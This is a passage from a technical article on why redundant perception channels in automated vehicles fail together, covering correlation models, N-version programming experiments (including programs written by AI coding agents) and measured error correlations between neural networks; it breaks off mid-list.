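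In the article, Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at Navigant Research, pointed out that the software combining the channels can have faults of its own. If it fails with probability q, the total failure probability for two channels is about c·p² + q. Testing the channels separately does not reduce q, which must stay below the system target however small c is. Engineers may be able to check a simple vote line by line, but deciding whether a shape in the camera image and a cluster of lidar points are the same pedestrian takes much more code.

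### The length of a trial

Multiplying 30,000 hours by 30,000 hours gives square hours, so the result makes sense only if one hour is the trial. Each channel fails in one hour out of 30,000, so both fail in one hour out of 900 million. If the trial is a day, each channel fails on one day in 1,250 and both fail on one day in 1.56 million, which is once in 37.5 million hours. If the trial is a minute, both fail once in 54 billion hours. The channels are identical in all three calculations, and only the assumption about independence differs.

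Gottschalk and colleagues multiply probabilities per kilometre. If they had assumed independence from one labelled frame to the next, with a frame every 10 metres, their total for two channels would have been 5.2 million frames instead of 52.2 million.

The effect is much larger in an example from Berk and colleagues. Three identical lidars or radars take a majority vote, and the system may make one dangerous error in 10⁷ hours. The sensors complete a measurement cycle every 0.05 seconds, and the calculation uses the cycle as the trial. If each sensor makes λ errors per hour and a trial lasts τ hours, a sensor fails in a given trial with probability λτ. The vote fails with a probability of about 3(λτ)² per trial, or 3λ²τ per hour. Setting this equal to 10⁻⁷ gives the tolerable error rate for each sensor:

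λ = √(10⁻⁷ / 3τ)

The first row below is the published result. The others repeat the calculation with longer trials and the same Bayesian test.

| Trial | Tolerable error rate per sensor | Assumed chance that a second sensor fails in the same trial | Error-free test per sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | One in 20 hours | 1 in 1.5 million | 40 hours |
| 1 second | One in 91 hours | 1 in 330,000 | 175 hours |
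| 1 minute | One in 710 hours | 1 in 42,000 | 1,360 hours |
| 1 hour | One in 5,500 hours | 1 in 5,500 | 10,500 hours |

A single sensor would need 19.2 million hours of testing to prove that it meets the same target. Redundancy appears to shorten the test by a factor of about 1,800 or almost half a million, depending on the trial.

Independence per cycle is a very strong physical assumption. It means that whatever makes one sensor fail in a given twentieth of a second leaves the other two as reliable as usual. This is hard to believe for three identical lidars, because a dark car that reflects laser light poorly does so for all of them. Berk and colleagues name such objects and strong gusts of rain as reasons redundant sensors may fail together, and they present the 40 hours as the extreme case of full independence.

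The short trial also assumes that errors are brief. If they last three seconds, errors in two sensors overlap whenever they begin within three seconds of each other. Even if the errors had unrelated causes, the vote among three sensors that each make one such error in 20 hours would fail about 1.2×10⁻⁵ times per hour, which is 120 times the target. If every sensor already met the target of 10⁻⁷ errors per hour alone, the per-cycle calculation would give the vote an error rate of 4.2×10⁻¹⁹ per hour. That is one error in roughly 20,000 times the age of the universe, which is not a credible rate for any physical system.

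A calculation that assumes independence per hour treats a sensor that makes an error as if it had failed for the whole hour. Errors by two sensors 40 minutes apart count as a joint failure, although the car could cope with them. This allows generously for errors that last seconds or minutes, such as those caused by low sun or a splash of mud. *Intel outlines AV limits of perception* (Spencer, 2021) reports that Mobileye also counts perception failures in hours of driving, so its figures are far more cautious than a calculation per frame would be. But counting by the hour still assumes that one sensor is no more likely to make an error in an hour when another does than in any other hour. An afternoon of heavy rain breaks this assumption because it raises the error rates of cameras and lidars together for hours.

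## How correlated errors change the failure probability

A shared condition such as heavy rain raises the joint failure probability by a factor that depends on the error correlation ρ and on how rare the failures are. If each of two channels fails once in 100,000 trials, a correlation of only 0.01 makes joint failures a thousand times as frequent as they would be if the channels failed independently.

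### The formula for two channels

Suppose two channels each fail with probability p in a trial. The product of their failure indicators is 1 only in a joint failure, so its average is the joint failure probability. The covariance of the indicators is this average minus p², the value under independence. Each indicator has a variance of p(1 − p), and the Pearson correlation is the covariance divided by that variance:

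ρ = (P(both fail) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Solving for the joint failure probability gives

P(both fail) = p² + ρ·p·(1 − p)

The first term is the product rule, and the second is the effect of the correlation. For the two letter networks, with p = 0.088 and ρ = 0.71, the terms are 0.008 and 0.057. Their sum is 0.065, which matches the 650 joint failures in 10,000 letters.

When failures are rare, 1 − p is close to 1. If ρ is also much larger than p, the p² term is negligible and the joint failure probability is about ρp. Making each channel ten times less likely to fail then makes the pair about ten times less likely to fail, instead of the hundred times it would be if failures were independent.

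Dividing the formula by p gives the chance that the second channel fails when the first has failed, which is p + ρ(1 − p). Berk and colleagues note that this is almost exactly ρ when errors are rare. A correlation of 0.01 therefore means that the second channel fails in about one of every hundred trials in which the first fails. If p is 10⁻⁵ and the channels are independent, it fails in only one of every 100,000 such trials.

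Dividing by p² instead gives the dependence factor:

c = 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p

The table applies these formulas to two channels that each fail once in 100,000 trials.

| Error correlation ρ | Chance that the second channel fails if the first does | Joint failure probability | Dependence factor c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 50,000 | 2×10⁻¹⁰ | 2 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 9,100 | 1.1×10⁻⁹ | 11 |
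| 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 2 | 5×10⁻⁶ | 50,000 |
| 1 | Certain | 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 |

If the channels have different failure probabilities p₁ and p₂, the correlation term for rare failures becomes ρ·√(p₁p₂), and a low ρ can be misleading. Suppose one channel fails once in 10,000 trials and the other once in a million. Even if the weaker channel fails every time the better one does, and so adds nothing, ρ is only 0.1, the highest value these failure rates allow. For channels with unequal failure rates, the conditional failure probability is safer to rely on than the correlation.

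### A correlation of 0.01

Mobileye's bound for a majority vote of three channels is 6·c·p². With p = 10⁻⁵ per hour and independent channels, the bound is 6×10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target of 10⁻⁹. If every pair of channels has a correlation ρ of 0.01, c is about 1,000 and the bound rises to about 6×10⁻⁷, or 600 times the target. For the bound to meet the target, ρ would have to be below about 7×10⁻⁶.

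The same correlation raises the failure probability by a much smaller factor when failures are common. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety analysis behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks away from the road. In a simplified example, three sensors encounter 1,000 pedestrians and miss none, one and two of them respectively. Werling and colleagues calculate that a majority vote would miss a pedestrian with a probability of 1.1×10⁻⁵ if the sensors' errors were independent. Testing the whole system to support that figure would take about 100,000 encounters, a hundred times as many. A correlation of 0.01 would raise the probability to at most 6.7×10⁻⁵, about six times the independent figure. The individual sensors miss about one pedestrian in 500, so c is only about 6.

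Gottschalk and colleagues calculate how much test data is needed when the correlation is 0.01. The joint failure probability is about p/100, so each channel can fail up to 100 times as often as the system is allowed to. In the low estimate for German traffic, this reduces the number of labelled frames needed from 1.5 trillion to 15 billion. With separate test data for each channel and the Bonferroni correction, the total is 36.9 billion frames, which would cost about €29 billion to label. Independent channels would need only 52.2 million. Gottschalk and colleagues add that correlations as low as 0.01 are rare in nature, and the networks in their basic comparisons had correlations between 0.57 and 0.74.

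These figures look much worse than Mobileye's argument implies, in which c = 100 would make each channel's test only ten times longer, because the two calculations hold different quantities constant. Mobileye keeps c fixed while the channels improve, so the joint failure probability falls with p². Gottschalk and colleagues keep ρ fixed, so it falls only with p, and c grows as the channels get better. With ρ fixed at 0.01, Mobileye's three channels would each have to reach a rate of one dangerous miss and one dangerous ghost per 60 million hours. Demonstrating that at 95% confidence would take about 180 million hours per channel, compared with three billion for testing the whole system.

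Either quantity can change, depending on which errors the developers remove. Suppose two channels each fail once in 10,000 trials, and a tenth of those failures are joint. If the developers correct all the errors that only one channel makes, each channel fails a tenth as often, but the joint failures remain and ρ rises from 0.1 to 1. If they correct the shared errors instead, each channel fails only a tenth less often, but the joint failures disappear. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on language models that write and test software, cites a finding by Goel and colleagues that errors correlate more strongly as models become more capable. It recommends measuring ρ again after every model update, and the same reasoning would apply to perception systems.

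### Three channels

With three channels, the correlation between each pair does not determine how often all three fail together, so calculating that probability requires a further assumption. Berk and colleagues use the beta-binomial model, in which the channels share a failure probability Θ that varies from trial to trial. The channels fail independently given Θ, but several are likely to fail together on a trial where Θ is high.

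The model draws Θ from a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters:

θ₁ = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and θ₂ = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ

These values make the mean of Θ equal to p and the correlation between any two channels' failures equal to ρ. The covariance of two failure indicators equals the variance of Θ, so their correlation is that variance divided by p(1 − p), which simplifies to 1/(θ₁ + θ₂ + 1). *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the derivation and applies the model to votes among a language model's answers.

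For rare failures, the second channel fails with probability ρ if the first has failed. The third then fails with probability 2ρ/(1 + ρ), almost twice as high when ρ is small, because two failures are stronger evidence of a difficult trial than one. This leads to two approximations:

P(all three fail) ≈ p · 2ρ²/(1 + ρ)

P(at least two fail) ≈ p · ρ(3 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

The first applies to missed hazards if any channel can raise the alarm, and the second applies if a majority must agree. With ρ = 0.01, a majority vote misses a hazard about 150 times as often as a system in which any channel can raise the alarm.

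The five letter networks provide a check on the model. Each misclassified about 9% of letters, and their errors had a mean correlation of 0.67. From these figures, the full beta-binomial formula predicts that all five fail on 4.1% of letters, close to the measured 4%. This match is encouraging, but it tests the model only where failures are common and provides little evidence about failures that occur once in a million trials.

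Berk and colleagues apply the calculation to three identical sensors that each make one dangerous error in 10⁷ hours and take a majority vote. If the sensors' errors were independent, the system would make an implausible 4.2×10⁻¹⁹ errors per hour. With ρ = 10⁻⁵, the rate is about 3×10⁻¹², roughly seven million times higher, though still far lower than that of any single sensor. For correlations below 0.01, they use a second model, by Gupta and Tao, because the beta-binomial formula causes numerical problems. The choice of model makes little difference in this range because the result depends almost entirely on pairs of failures.

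They then calculate how long each sensor must be tested if the vote as a whole is allowed at most one error in 10⁷ hours. The table gives their results for correlations of 0, 10⁻⁴ and 1. Its other values follow from the same models and Bayesian test.

| Error correlation ρ | Error-free test per sensor | Reduction compared with a single sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 hours | 480,000-fold |
| 10⁻⁵ | 580 hours | 33,000-fold |
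| 10⁻⁴ | 5,900 hours | 3,300-fold |
| 0.01 | 570,000 hours | 34-fold |
| 0.1 | 5.1 million hours | 3.8-fold |
| 0.5 | 16 million hours | 1.2-fold |
| 1 | 19.2 million hours | None |

One car driving nonstop could complete the test for one sensor in about eight months at ρ = 10⁻⁴, but finishing in the same time at ρ = 0.01 would take a hundred cars. This target is a hundred times less strict than Mobileye's.

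The correlation also removes most of the dependence on trial length that made the 40 hours doubtful. When ρ is small but still large enough to dominate, the vote makes about 3ρλ errors per hour, where λ is the error rate of one sensor, and this rate doesn't explicitly include the trial length. But ρ itself depends on the trial length, so a tester has to use the same trial length to measure ρ and the failure probability.

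*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a review of ways to shorten test drives, presents the binomial model for independent sensor errors and the beta-binomial model for dependent ones. It rates the effect of redundancy as easy to quantify with these models, but says it may be difficult to combine tests of separate channels into a confidence level for the whole system. The test durations above avoid this problem because they assume that ρ is known.

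### The beta factor in reliability engineering

Engineers who build safety equipment for industrial plants have dealt with correlated failures for decades. Their most common method is the beta-factor model, which Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, explains in lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. It splits a component's failure rate λ into an independent part and a part with a common cause:

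λ = λ_independent + λ_common, with β = λ_common/λ

β is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause and so affect all the components. The remaining failures have independent causes and affect one component each. For two channels, the joint failure probability is about βp + (1 − β)²p², so β is practically the same as ρ when failures are rare.

Engineers can estimate β from failure data, expert judgement or a checklist. The checklist in IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, has about 40 yes-or-no questions about matters such as physical separation, different technology and staff training. According to Rausand, it gives values from 0.5% to 5% for the logic units that process signals, and from 1% to 10% for sensors. An engineer who uses it therefore cannot claim that a second sensor makes failures more than 100 times rarer. Gottschalk and colleagues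 calculated the same limit for ρ = 0.01, and under the standard it applies only to the best-protected sensors. These ranges come from plant equipment and may not suit neural networks, whose measured correlations are much higher, but they show that a calculation with β = 0 would be very unusual in an established safety industry.

The model has a weakness that matters for perception. Rausand notes that it allows either one component to fail or all of them. Many common causes have less drastic effects. In one of his examples, damp air in a room makes every gas detector more likely to fail, but the detectors usually fail at different times. The beta-binomial model represents such causes better because a difficult trial raises every channel's failure probability without necessarily making them all fail.

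The second weakness appears when engineers remove a common cause, which lowers β. If they leave λ unchanged in the calculation, the independent failure rate rises by as much as the common-cause rate falls, as though the removed failures had become independent. Rausand mentions an alternative, the C-factor model, which defines the common-cause failure rate as a fraction of the independent rate, so removing common-cause failures lowers the total.

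The estimated benefit of a third channel can depend considerably on the choice of model. The table compares three modelling assumptions for a system that fails only if all three channels fail, where failures are rare and each pair of channels has a failure correlation of 0.01.

| Assumption | Chance that the third channel fails if the other two have | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-factor model | Almost certain | 100-fold |
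| Gottschalk and colleagues | 10% | 1,000-fold |
| Beta-binomial model | 2% | 5,000-fold |

Gottschalk and colleagues assume that the third channel's failures also have a correlation of 0.01 with the joint failures of the first two. The low German estimate then falls to 1.5 billion frames, or about 6.1 billion with separate test data and the Bonferroni correction. The paper gives 5.04 billion because it applies the correction for 99.99% confidence instead of 95%. Two-channel measurements cannot show which row is right. Under a majority vote, the choice of model matters much less, because the probability that at least two channels fail lies between ρp and 3ρp whichever model applies.

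Engineers can also model the causes of joint failures individually instead of using a single factor. In Rausand's example of two pressure sensors, a blocked shared pipe and a calibration mistake appear as separate events in the analysis. Werling and colleagues model BMW's system with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which conditions influence which errors. Rain, for instance, shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the distance the car needs to stop. They keep a weak influence in the model if it affects several channels, because its small effect on each one may still increase the risk of a joint failure. This approach uses more of what engineers know, but it can only include causes they have identified.

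### The value of a strongly correlated channel

A second channel is still useful when its errors are highly correlated with those of the first. At ρ = 0.5, it detects half of the hazards that the first channel misses. If missed hazards caused 100 crashes a year in a fleet with one channel, they would cause about 50 with two, provided that either channel could make the car brake.

The rule for combining the channels matters a great deal at this level of correlation. In the beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.5 and rare failures, the probability that all n channels miss a hazard is p/n, so three channels cut the misses to a third. A majority vote of three reduces them by only 17%. Adding more channels to the vote can never reduce them by more than about 31%, because most of the channels fail in the most difficult trials, however many channels there are. By contrast, in the original theory of Avizienis,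 as described in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, the failure probability of a majority vote falls exponentially with the number of independent versions.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites a software test by Ron and colleagues, in which a majority vote among three programs written by AI agents reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues, in which combining different models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors were independent. Both improvements are worthwhile for a developer who wants fewer failures.

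At ρ = 0.5, redundancy does little to reduce the testing a developer needs for a proof, because each channel may fail only twice as often as the system. With the Bonferroni correction, each channel must complete about 1.85/p_tol trials without a failure, so testing the two separately takes about 3.7/p_tol trials, compared with 3/p_tol for testing the pair directly. Separate tests need more data than a direct test whenever ρ is above about 0.4. Running both channels on the same frames would halve the labelling, but under the low German estimate, more than 900 billion frames would still need labels.

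## Why separately built systems fail on the same inputs

Two teams that never communicate can still build systems with correlated failures, simply because some inputs are harder than others and both systems tend to fail on the hard ones. Eckhardt and Lee proved this for N-version programs at NASA in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), and their argument applies equally to neural networks.

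### The difficulty function

Eckhardt and Lee considered all the programs that different programmers might write for one specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of these programs that fail on x. They called θ the intensity of coincident errors. Later researchers call θ(x) the difficulty of x, and θ the difficulty function.

For a neural network, the population consists of the networks that repeated training would produce. Training starts from random values and usually takes the examples in random order, so each run gives a slightly different network. θ(x) is the share of these networks that fail on scene x.

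Suppose a developer draws two systems separately from this population and gives both the same input. Each fails with probability θ(x), and because the draws are separate, both fail with probability θ(x)². On any single input, then, the failures are independent. To get the joint failure probability in use, average θ² over all inputs, weighted by how often they occur. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

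P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

where p, the average of θ, is the failure probability of one system. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise it is positive, and the systems fail together more often than the product rule predicts. As in the beta-binomial model, the error correlation ρ is this variance divided by p(1 − p).

Suppose that 1% of scenes are hard, with θ = 0.1, and the rest are easy, with θ = 0.0001. One channel then fails with probability

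p = 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011

and both fail with probability

0.01 × 0.1² + 0.99 × 0.0001² ≈ 0.0001

If the channels failed independently, both would fail on the same scene with probability p², or about 1.2×10⁻⁶. The dependence factor c is therefore about 83, and ρ is about 0.09. A failure in one channel is evidence that the scene is hard, since 91% of failures happen in the hard 1% of scenes. The second channel therefore fails in 9% of the scenes in which the first has failed, compared with 0.11% of all scenes, even though neither channel influences the other.

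Eliminating every failure in easy scenes would therefore reduce joint failures by only 0.01%, while halving θ in hard scenes would cut them to a quarter.

Programs that rarely fail can still have correlated failures. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, about 99% of inputs cause no failures in any program, and no input makes more than a tenth of the programs fail. A single program fails with a probability of 2×10⁻⁴, and the error correlation is only 0.03. A majority vote of five programs would make failures about a hundred times rarer, but if the programs failed independently, it would make them more than 100,000 times rarer. Getting the failure probability below 10⁻⁹ would take 17 programs, instead of the five needed under independence.

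On inputs with θ above 0.5, adding programs makes a wrong majority more likely. This explains the 31% limit in the beta-binomial example, which is Eckhardt and Lee's model with a beta distribution for θ.

The theorem describes an average over many possible pairs of programs. As Eckhardt and Lee point out, two particular programs may share no failing inputs even if θ varies. The theorem gives a carmaker good reason to expect correlation between its particular pair of channels, but only measurement can establish how large it is.

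### Two different development processes

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to systems that come from different development processes. If process A has the difficulty function θ_A and process B has θ_B, the joint failure probability is the average of their product:

P(both fail) = p_A·p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be zero or negative. It is zero if the inputs that are hard for A are, on average, no harder or easier for B than other inputs, and negative if they are easier for B. In principle, two systems can therefore fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

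The table applies this to a camera channel and a lidar channel. Each has the failure rates from the example above, and 1% of scenes are hard for each, but the number of scenes that are hard for both varies.

| Camera's hard scenes that are also hard for the lidar | Joint failure probability | Dependence factor c | Error correlation ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 0.09 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 98,000 | 8.4 | 0.008 |
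| 1 in 100 (chance level) | 1 in 830,000 | 1 | 0 |
| None | 1 in 4.8 million | 0.17 | −0.0009 |

Even if the lidar works well in nine out of ten scenes that are hard for the camera, the two channels still fail together eight times as often as independent ones would. Darkness is hard mainly for the camera, but heavy rain is hard for both sensors, and so is a pedestrian who is far away or half hidden behind a van. A small share of scenes that are hard for both can account for most of the joint failures.

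Two networks that share a camera are more likely to fail on the same inputs because a nearly black frame, for example, is hard for both. If they also learn from the same training set, a gap in that set makes the same scenes hard for both. A different network design reduces the covariance only if it changes which scenes are hard.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Eckhardt and Lee had almost no data to estimate θ, so they used invented distributions. The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). In their experiment, 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. Each program read simulated radar echoes and used 15 conditions, many of them geometric, to decide whether to launch a missile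 interceptor.

Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the task with each other. They accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests, and they used a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter the same faults out of all of them. They then ran every program on the same million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 output values differed from those of a carefully checked reference program.

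Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have led to only 127 such inputs, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the blog The Shape of Code. The difference is about 100 standard deviations. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

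Programs written 3,000 miles apart still failed on the same inputs. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on 936, including all 323. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3.

Some programmers made the same mistake. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give a different answer in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. However, Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), add that many coincident failures came from seemingly unrelated faults, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. These faults were linked by the computation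 required for the inputs that triggered them.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that testing removes individual mistakes more easily than shared ones. The second explanation would be a problem for developers who rely on debugging, because the remaining errors would be the ones their channels share. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models how debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

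Majority voting among three programs still cut the average failure rate by a factor of about 18 compared with a single program, to about 40 inputs in a million. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one input in a million.

### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the two researchers who proposed N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that a classroom exercise was not a fair test. They regarded the method as a disciplined process, which Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes as including diversity requirements, communication protocols and rules for isolating the teams. They pointed to their own six-version experiment at UCLA, in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of those faults was identical.

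Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The UCLA group had published neither failure rates nor a statistical test. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms in detail, which left the programmers less room to differ than the short specification used in 1986. A NASA study of 20 programs, led by Eckhardt, had reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson, and its team included John Kelly, one of their critics.

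Knight and Leveson had the stronger case that separately built versions do not fail independently, but their critics may have been right that a better development process reduces coincident failures. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2005 experiment by Cai and colleagues in which better training, a stable specification and a cleaner development protocol made such failures much rarer. In *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini consider the assumption of independence untenable. They see clear evidence that diversity improves reliability somewhat, but no agreement on how much.

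Knight and Leveson claimed less than their critics implied. They limited their conclusion to the one program they tested and did not argue that N-version programming was useless.

### Programs written by AI agents

Writing 27 versions of a program once took a class of students. AI coding agents now do it cheaply, and three 2026 studies used language models to repeat or extend the early experiments.

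*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* reuses the 1986 specification, acceptance procedure and number of tests. The researchers combined five agent systems with 23 language models and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test.

| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the main test | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
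| Mean failures per program in a million tests | 702 | 387 |
| Coincident failures expected under independence | 127 | 115 |
| Coincident failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |

The overall excess of joint failures is smaller than in 1986, but one very poor program distorts the comparison because its 10,469 failures raise the number expected under independence. The 17 Rust programs alone failed together on 419 inputs, compared with five expected if their failures were independent.

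Programs written in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs. This happened in 81 of the 146 cross-language pairs for which the researchers could calculate an error correlation. Most failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can cover them if they form an obtuse triangle.

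A broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covers 224 programming-contest problems and 12 language models. On average, 66% of the pairs of faulty programs failed together significantly more often than they would if their failures were independent. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, the figure was 72%.

Majority votes among three programs achieved 44% of the gain that independence would have brought when the programs came from different models, and 27% when they came from the same model. Changing the instructions to the model made almost no difference. Even the best pair of models was slightly less reliable than the best single model, at 0.97 compared with 0.98.

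The researchers also read some of the faulty code. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of judging a grid by its overall dimensions instead of its layout. Programs can therefore look more diverse in a test than they are, and a different set of inputs might make them fail together.

Almeida and colleagues applied both theorems to three contest problems. They compared programs from 14 language models with thousands that people wrote before such models were in common use. A pair failed only if both programs failed. For a problem about dividing factorials, the table shows how much less often pairs failed than single programs, when single programs failed with an average probability of 10⁻⁵.

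| Pair | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|
| Two AI-written programs | 119-fold |
| Two human-written programs | 212-fold |
| One of each | 407-fold |
| Independent failures (theoretical) | 100,000-fold |

The mixed pair did best, as Littlewood and Miller's theorem would suggest if people and language models find different inputs hard, but it still did much worse than independent programs would have. In another of the three problems, some mixed pairs did better than independent programs would have. On 3,725 of that problem's 5,000 test inputs, human-written programs failed about 43% of the time and programs from commercial models about 2.5%.

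These results warrant caution because, at very low failure rates, a single remaining type of fault can dominate the estimate. The largest improvement, a factor of 2.9 million, came from pairing human-written programs with unreliable AI-written ones. Almeida and colleagues attribute the reliability of those pairs almost entirely to the human-written program. The problems the programs solve are also small and well specified, unlike the task of recognising everything that may appear on a road.

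### Common causes in perception

Almeida and colleagues suspect that language models make similar mistakes because they learn from much of the same public code. Perception networks have the same weakness. If a training set contains few examples of people in wheelchairs, every network trained on it is likely to miss some wheelchair users.

Collecting a second dataset helps only partly if both datasets come from ordinary driving in similar places, because the same objects are rare in both. Developers also often record camera and lidar data on the same drives, so both channels lack training examples of the same situations.

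Shared pretrained models are another cause. Developers often adapt a network already trained on a large, general collection of images to driving. Two channels built from the same network start with the same internal features. If those features barely distinguish a pale trailer from a bright sky, both channels have to learn the difference from a much smaller set of driving data.

Labelling errors can teach both networks the same mistake and also keep testing from revealing it. Suppose the labellers regularly overlook people sitting on the kerb. Both networks then learn to treat such people as background, and if the same labellers prepare the test data, the test counts both misses as correct. Automatic labelling can have the same effect if one large network labels the data for both channels.

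A shared list of object types can act like a faulty specification. If the list omits fallen cargo, two teams may both build networks that ignore it.

Using different sensors is not enough to keep channels from failing together on rare objects. A lidar may measure the surface of an overturned lorry accurately, but a network trained only on upright vehicles may not report it, and the camera network may fail for the same reason. For the channels to fail separately, their software must also interpret the measurements differently.

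Partial occlusion affects both cameras and lidars, because they need a clear line of sight and sit close together on the car. A child stepping out from between parked vehicles is half hidden from both. If an object is completely hidden, the labellers usually cannot see it either, so failing to detect it may not count as a miss.

Bad weather often combines several causes of shared failure. Heavy rain and snow impair both sensors and are also rare in training data from dry regions. A half-hidden pedestrian in a snowstorm may be hard for both channels to detect because the pedestrian is partly blocked from view, the snow impairs the sensors, and the training data contains few similar scenes. Replacing one sensor may remove only one of these causes.

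### Deliberate attacks

Eckhardt and Lee weight each input by how often it occurs, but an attacker can choose the input. A scene that occurs once in a billion kilometres of ordinary traffic has almost no effect on ρ, the correlation between the channels' failures, even though someone could stage it every day. A low correlation in normal driving is therefore not evidence that the channels would withstand an attack.

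An attacker needs only one input that defeats several channels at once. Researchers have found that images altered to fool one network often fool others trained for the same task, even if their designs differ. Different sensors make an attack harder, because a printed pattern that misleads a camera network does not change the shape that a lidar measures. But both channels may still handle the same object or condition badly.

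The voting rule also affects how many channels an attacker has to fool. If any single channel can make the car brake, an attacker has to fool all of them to hide an obstacle, but only the weakest to cause an emergency stop.

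## Measured error correlation between neural networks, and attempts to lower it

The measured error correlation ρ between neural networks doing the same visual task usually lies between about 0.2 and 0.75. Separate training data and different sensor views lower it somewhat. Special training can lower it much further but also makes the networks less accurate.

### Changing the data, the design or the starting values

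Gottschalk and colleagues tested whether separate development makes errors independent. They trained pairs of small networks to classify handwritten letters from the EMNIST dataset and images from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes. They varied the training images, the architecture (the arrangement of layers) and the method of setting the random starting weights, and ran every combination ten times.

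The table shows four of the eight combinations. The "both wrong" columns follow from ρ and the average accuracy, assuming the two networks are equally accurate.

| What the networks share | Letters: ρ | Accuracy | Both wrong | Pictures: ρ | Accuracy | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data, architecture and starting recipe | 0.71 | 91.2% | 6.5% | 0.73 | 72.3% | 22% |
| Data only | 0.71 | 91.1% | 6.5% | 0.74 | 72.1% | 23% |
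| Architecture and starting recipe | 0.58 | 89.7% | 6.5% | 0.66 | 66.1% | 26% |
| None of these | 0.58 | 89.6% | 6.5% | 0.65 | 66.3% | 26% |

Only the training data made a clear difference. Even pairs that shared nothing failed a statistical test of independence, as did every other combination.

The lower correlation did not make the pairs more reliable, because the individual networks had become less accurate. With separate data, the two networks still failed together on 6.5% of letters, and they failed together on pictures more often than before.

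That loss of accuracy is puzzling, because Gottschalk and colleagues write that every network learned from half of the available images, so that no pair had an advantage. A network's accuracy should then not depend on which images its partner saw, yet on CIFAR-10 the networks with separate data were six percentage points less accurate. If they had fewer images to learn from, their lower accuracy may explain part of the fall in ρ.

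The result for architecture is also narrow, because the two designs tested were similar. One network had two convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, and the other had three. The two starting recipes were close variants too. Networks with very different designs might share fewer errors, as some later experiments described below suggest.

### Grouping images by uncertainty

If the correlation arises only because some letters are harder than others, it should disappear among letters of equal difficulty. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated difficulty from the networks' uncertainty, measured as the entropy of the probabilities that a network assigns to the classes. Entropy is low if almost all of the probability goes to one class and high if it is spread over many. They added the two networks' entropies for each image and sorted the images by this sum into eight groups of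 equal size.

| Group | Letters, all shared | Letters, nothing shared | Pictures, all shared | Pictures, nothing shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most certain) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 8 (least certain) | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

The correlation was lowest in the least certain group, but still too high for the errors to be independent. Uncertainty therefore explains only part of the shared difficulty, or measures it poorly.

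The values near 1 need caution because they may depend on very few images. Networks seldom make mistakes when both are almost certain. Suppose five of the roughly 8,200 letters in a group carry the wrong label, and both networks read every letter correctly. The test then records five joint failures and no others, so ρ is exactly 1. A high ρ in a confident group may therefore reflect wrong labels more than errors the networks share.

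### Training networks to avoid each other's mistakes

Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to reduce the correlation during training, by adding a penalty for shared mistakes. It works as follows:

1. Networks A and B both classify a training image.
2. If A is wrong, the training program looks up the probability q that B gives to A's wrong answer.
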